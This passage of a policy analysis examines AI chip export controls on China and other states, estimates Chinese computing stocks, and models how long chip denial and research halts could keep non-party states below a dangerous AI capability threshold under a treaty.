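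The shortage limits large commercial exports, but it would hardly restrict a sale Beijing wanted for political reasons. In published specifications, 200 Ascend 950s would match 100 H100s, and Huawei makes that many chips in little more than an hour. China has supplied reactors to Pakistan despite other suppliers' objections, and it could likewise supply chips to a close partner.

China would also have reasons to hold back. It may not want unpredictable neighbours to build powerful AI, and it could instead offer them access to its models or rented computing, which it can withdraw. Buyers would face a legal risk too. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because they were probably made with American technology. A Gulf state that buys tens of thousands of Nvidia chips would be reluctant to risk that supply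 for a much smaller one from Huawei. Russia and Iran have no such access to lose, so the warning gives them little reason to refuse Huawei's chips.

China could also sell chipmaking tools. Its etching and deposition tools already compete with foreign ones, but it builds only a handful of immersion DUV machines a year and can't spare any. By the 2030s, if the forecasts are right, it might be able to equip an entire 7-nanometre fab in another country. An allied coalition would then have little to withhold from any state on good terms with Beijing, and only a US–China coalition could close off this source.

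## How long does denial limit what a state can do with AI?

After four years of American controls, Chinese companies still have access to many AI chips. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that they had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table breaks down that total by source.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
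| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

A second ChinaTalk study also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs instead of counting chips. Its author acknowledges that both figures could be wrong by similar amounts. They may be too low, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be about 1.5 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

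American companies have far more. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns around 5 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar gap based on customs records, with 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself.

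The gap probably widened in 2026. A forecast from early in the year was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents), with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. That central figure is less than 5% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that IFP expected the United States to produce (cited by the Hudson Institute). But the forecast assumed that legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of China's new computing power. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong. Without any H200s, the central forecast falls to about 130,000 B300-equivalents, which is below the 90% interval.

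Chinese models lag less than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 they have trailed the best American models by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that by 3 December the best openly released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag may grow again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months as China's developers face tighter controls.

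If progress depended only on computing power, the lag would be longer. The computation in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a seventh of its rivals' computing power would reach each size of run more than a year after them. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through good engineering and partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They have also had American chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of their 103 models from 2024. The short lag is therefore evidence of what leaky controls achieve, and a state that suppliers had fully cut off might be much further behind.

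### Does DeepSeek show that chip controls fail?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It credits better memory management and synthetic (AI-generated) training data rather than the most advanced chips. If developers can keep finding savings like these, restricting chips will not limit them permanently.

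DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it looks that efficient methods can make up for denied chips. The company reportedly had a few thousand American chips, Nvidia H800s, to train on. Its methods for saving computation also help anyone else who adopts them. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed for a given model. A company with 10,000 chips can now do what used to take 20,000, but a rival with 100,000 chips that adopts the same method can do what used to take 200,000, and so keeps its tenfold lead.

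Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and the companies say so too. On 18 November 2026, two days after Washington announced its rule on remote access, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Kok and colleagues. Tencent warned that its next Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its target for new data centres. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, also concludes that computing shortages are holding them back.

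Executives have an obvious reason to blame Washington for delays, but other businesses have acted as if the shortage is real. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. An analyst told them that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Before the new rule, IFP had expected the computing power that Chinese firms could rent abroad to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million during 2027.

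Export controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in 2026, also blames a lack of capital, especially at start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without controls, Chinese companies would have more chips, but probably still fewer than the largest American companies.

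Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that the controls make chips harder to get in the short term, but see little evidence that the resulting performance gap will last, given the quick progress of Chinese memory makers and chip designers. But they also cite a forecast that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. China's total computing power could therefore fall further behind even if its best chip caught up with Nvidia's.

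### Keeping a state behind, or keeping it below a limit

Denial can keep a state behind the frontier for as long as the suppliers keep advancing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a state would have to more than triple the capacity of its largest site every year to stay equally far behind. Better algorithms do little to narrow the gap if both sides can use them.

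Once a treaty halts frontier AI, the parties need to keep non-party states below a fixed level of dangerous capability. Better algorithms bring those states closer to that level every year, even if they never get another chip.

A simple formula shows how long the limit might hold. Let $R$ be the computation needed today to train a model with the dangerous capability, and let $A$ be the computation that the state can put into one training run. Better algorithms divide the requirement by $a$ each year. Changes in the state's stock of chips multiply what it can do by $b$ each year. The state can train the model once

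$$A \times b^t = \frac{R}{a^t}$$

Solving for $t$, the number of years until then, gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/A)}{\ln(a \times b)}$$

Nobody knows $R$, but suppose it is $10^{27}$ FLOP, about twice the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above this level. Suppose also that the state has the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example, which can perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. The table gives the number of years before the state could start the dangerous run.

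| Yearly fall in the requirement | Stock shrinks by 10% a year ($b = 0.9$) | Stock stays constant ($b = 1$) | Stock doubles every year ($b = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold ($a = 3$) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold ($a = 10$) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 60-fold ($a = 60$) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Stopping all new supply limits what the state can do with AI for a little over a year if algorithms improve slowly, and for only weeks if they improve very fast. Waiting for the state's chips to wear out adds almost no time, because over five years the stock would shrink by about 40%, while the requirement would fall 243-fold even at the slowest rate in the table.

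Refusing a state chips before it has many helps more than cutting it off afterwards. With 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000, the state would need another 2.1 years at $a = 3$, one year at $a = 10$ and about seven months at $a = 60$.

The state could also run its chips for longer. If it trained for a year instead of 100 days, it could start 14 months sooner and finish about five months sooner at $a = 3$. At the faster rates, it would finish sooner by waiting for improved algorithms and then doing a short run.

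### How fast do algorithms improve?

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Denial would limit the state in the example for three years at the slowest rate and ten months at the fastest.

Estimates can differ this much because researchers can hold capability constant in different ways. They could compare models that predict text equally well, or models that score equally on mathematics and programming tests. Test scores also benefit from better fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation, so comparisons based on them tend to give a higher $a$. Some of that gain may be narrow, since developers can train models for the kinds of questions that appear on tests.

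The right figure for a denied state depends on what everyone else is doing. A high figure is plausible for a state that follows a few months behind the leaders, because it can copy their methods and distil their models. If the parties have stopped before anyone builds a dangerous model, the state has no such model to distil and must discover the remaining methods itself. A low figure then seems more appropriate, but even that figure describes an industry in which thousands of researchers share ideas and test them on enormous clusters, so a small state working alone would probably be slower.

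All these estimates also describe capabilities that somebody has already reached, so they may not hold for superintelligence.

### What a research halt would change

The parties can't control $a$ by withholding chips, but they could reduce it by restricting their own research. Barnett considers a regime, based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which states would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

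If a research halt reduced $a$ to 1.5, the state with 10,000 H100s would need 8.3 years instead of 3.1, and a state with 1,000 would need about 14. The value of 1.5 is only illustrative, since no government has tried to stop a field of research this large and open.

Barnett thinks it helps the parties that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. A government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might attract attention. The parties could interview researchers regularly about their work, but this would fail if the researchers moved to a state that refused to cooperate. A wealthy non-party state could make them good offers, particularly after a treaty had ended their work at home.

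Restrictions on people would matter much less if AI systems could do the research, because a non-party state could then use copies of an existing model as researchers. Denying it chips would still limit how many copies it could run and how many experiments they could try, but the parties could no longer control $a$ just by controlling their own scientists.

### How the limit could fail early

The formula assumes that a state must train the dangerous model itself, from scratch, and on one cluster. Each of these assumptions could be wrong.

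A state denied chips doesn't have to train a dangerous model if it can obtain the model's weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with openly released weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed models. A state with a few hundred smuggled chips can therefore already run models almost as good as the best closed ones.

A state could also modify a released model to make it more dangerous. This takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues separately limits further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP. A hundred H100s could perform that much computation in 29 days.

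Some models give better answers when they use more computation on each question. Barnett notes that this could make a model dangerous even if its training stayed below the limit. Chip denial still helps if the extra computation is large, because the state would then need a big cluster to run the model as well as to train it.

**Distributed training.** Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let separate clusters work for longer between exchanges, so ordinary internet connections can link them. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on this. If the methods become good enough, $A$ will depend on all the chips a state can access rather than those in its largest data centre. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each would have the same total computing power as the cluster in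 the example, and satellite images would probably not reveal any of them. The state could also combine its own chips with clusters rented in several countries under different names.

The parties could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. Neither measure would apply inside a non-party state unless its government agreed.

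Even if none of these things happened, algorithmic progress could eventually make chip control useless. Under the same assumptions, a single H100 running for a year would be enough to train the dangerous model after about ten years at $a = 3$, five at $a = 10$ and less than three at $a = 60$. Progress may well slow long before then, but nobody has shown where it would stop. Barnett thinks controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough.

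### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Political failures are often reversible. A state that refuses inspections may accept them later, and governments unwilling to punish violations may change their minds.

Barnett thinks losing track of chips or chipmaking is harder to reverse. Governments could still find hidden chips or shut down an untracked fab, but only with a lot of political support. Barnett considers other losses almost impossible to reverse, mostly those involving knowledge and software, such as continued algorithmic progress, a much more efficient new way of building AI, and the development or release of a dangerous model. Once a method is public, anyone can use it, and a government that deletes a model can't prove to its rivals that no copy survives.

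Denying chips therefore works best against losses that governments could partly repair anyway, and least well against permanent ones. It still helps, because a state with few chips is less likely to build a model that could never be taken back. Barnett also warns that governments may pass a point of no return without any clear sign beforehand. He therefore recommends that they restrict exports of chipmaking equipment now, sending it only to places that would probably comply with a future agreement.

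Some controls would weaken faster than others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because data centres are much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster in the example. If a dangerous run takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today, then after about three years at $a = 3$, or ten months at $a = 60$, it would fit into a data centre that satellites might miss.

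Controls on fabs would weaken later, since even a simple fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. Tracking new chips and refusing to transfer them should remain effective longest. If suppliers tracked every new chip, the parties would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. This is a strong reason to start tracking chips before there is a treaty, because each year of untracked sales adds to the stock the parties would later have to find.

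### How the two coalitions compare

A US–China coalition could hold down every term in the formula. Most states outside it would start with few chips, so $A$ would be small. They would have no major supplier, so $b$ would stay close to 1 apart from the effect of smuggling. Most of the leading AI developers would be inside the coalition, so a research halt could reduce $a$. The coalition could also stop Chinese and American companies from releasing the weights of new models, but it could not recall weights already released. Under these conditions, denial might last five to ten years against a state with a few thousand chips. It would last much less time if a dangerous model turns out to need far less than $10^{27}$ FLOP.

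An allied coalition could limit a small state's AI by denying it chips only if China also refused to supply them, and the coalition could not control Chinese research or model releases. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, and any state outside the agreement can download its successors if Moonshot keeps releasing their weights.

The formula gives no delay for China. Performing $10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s at a realistic speed, and China has made chips nominally equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. These chips are slower in practice and spread over many companies and sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. But a government determined to do one very large run could gather the chips at one site, or split the work across several sites and wait longer.

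The allies could keep China behind by continuing to advance, as the United States does now, but they would then be building the systems that the treaty is meant to prevent. If they stopped, China would catch up with their released models in three to nine months at its recent pace, and could then go further. Denial would slow its progress beyond that point, perhaps considerably, because China would have fewer chips for experiments and could no longer learn from stronger American models. The allies could use the time to negotiate with China, but they could not safely assume that they had more than a year or two.
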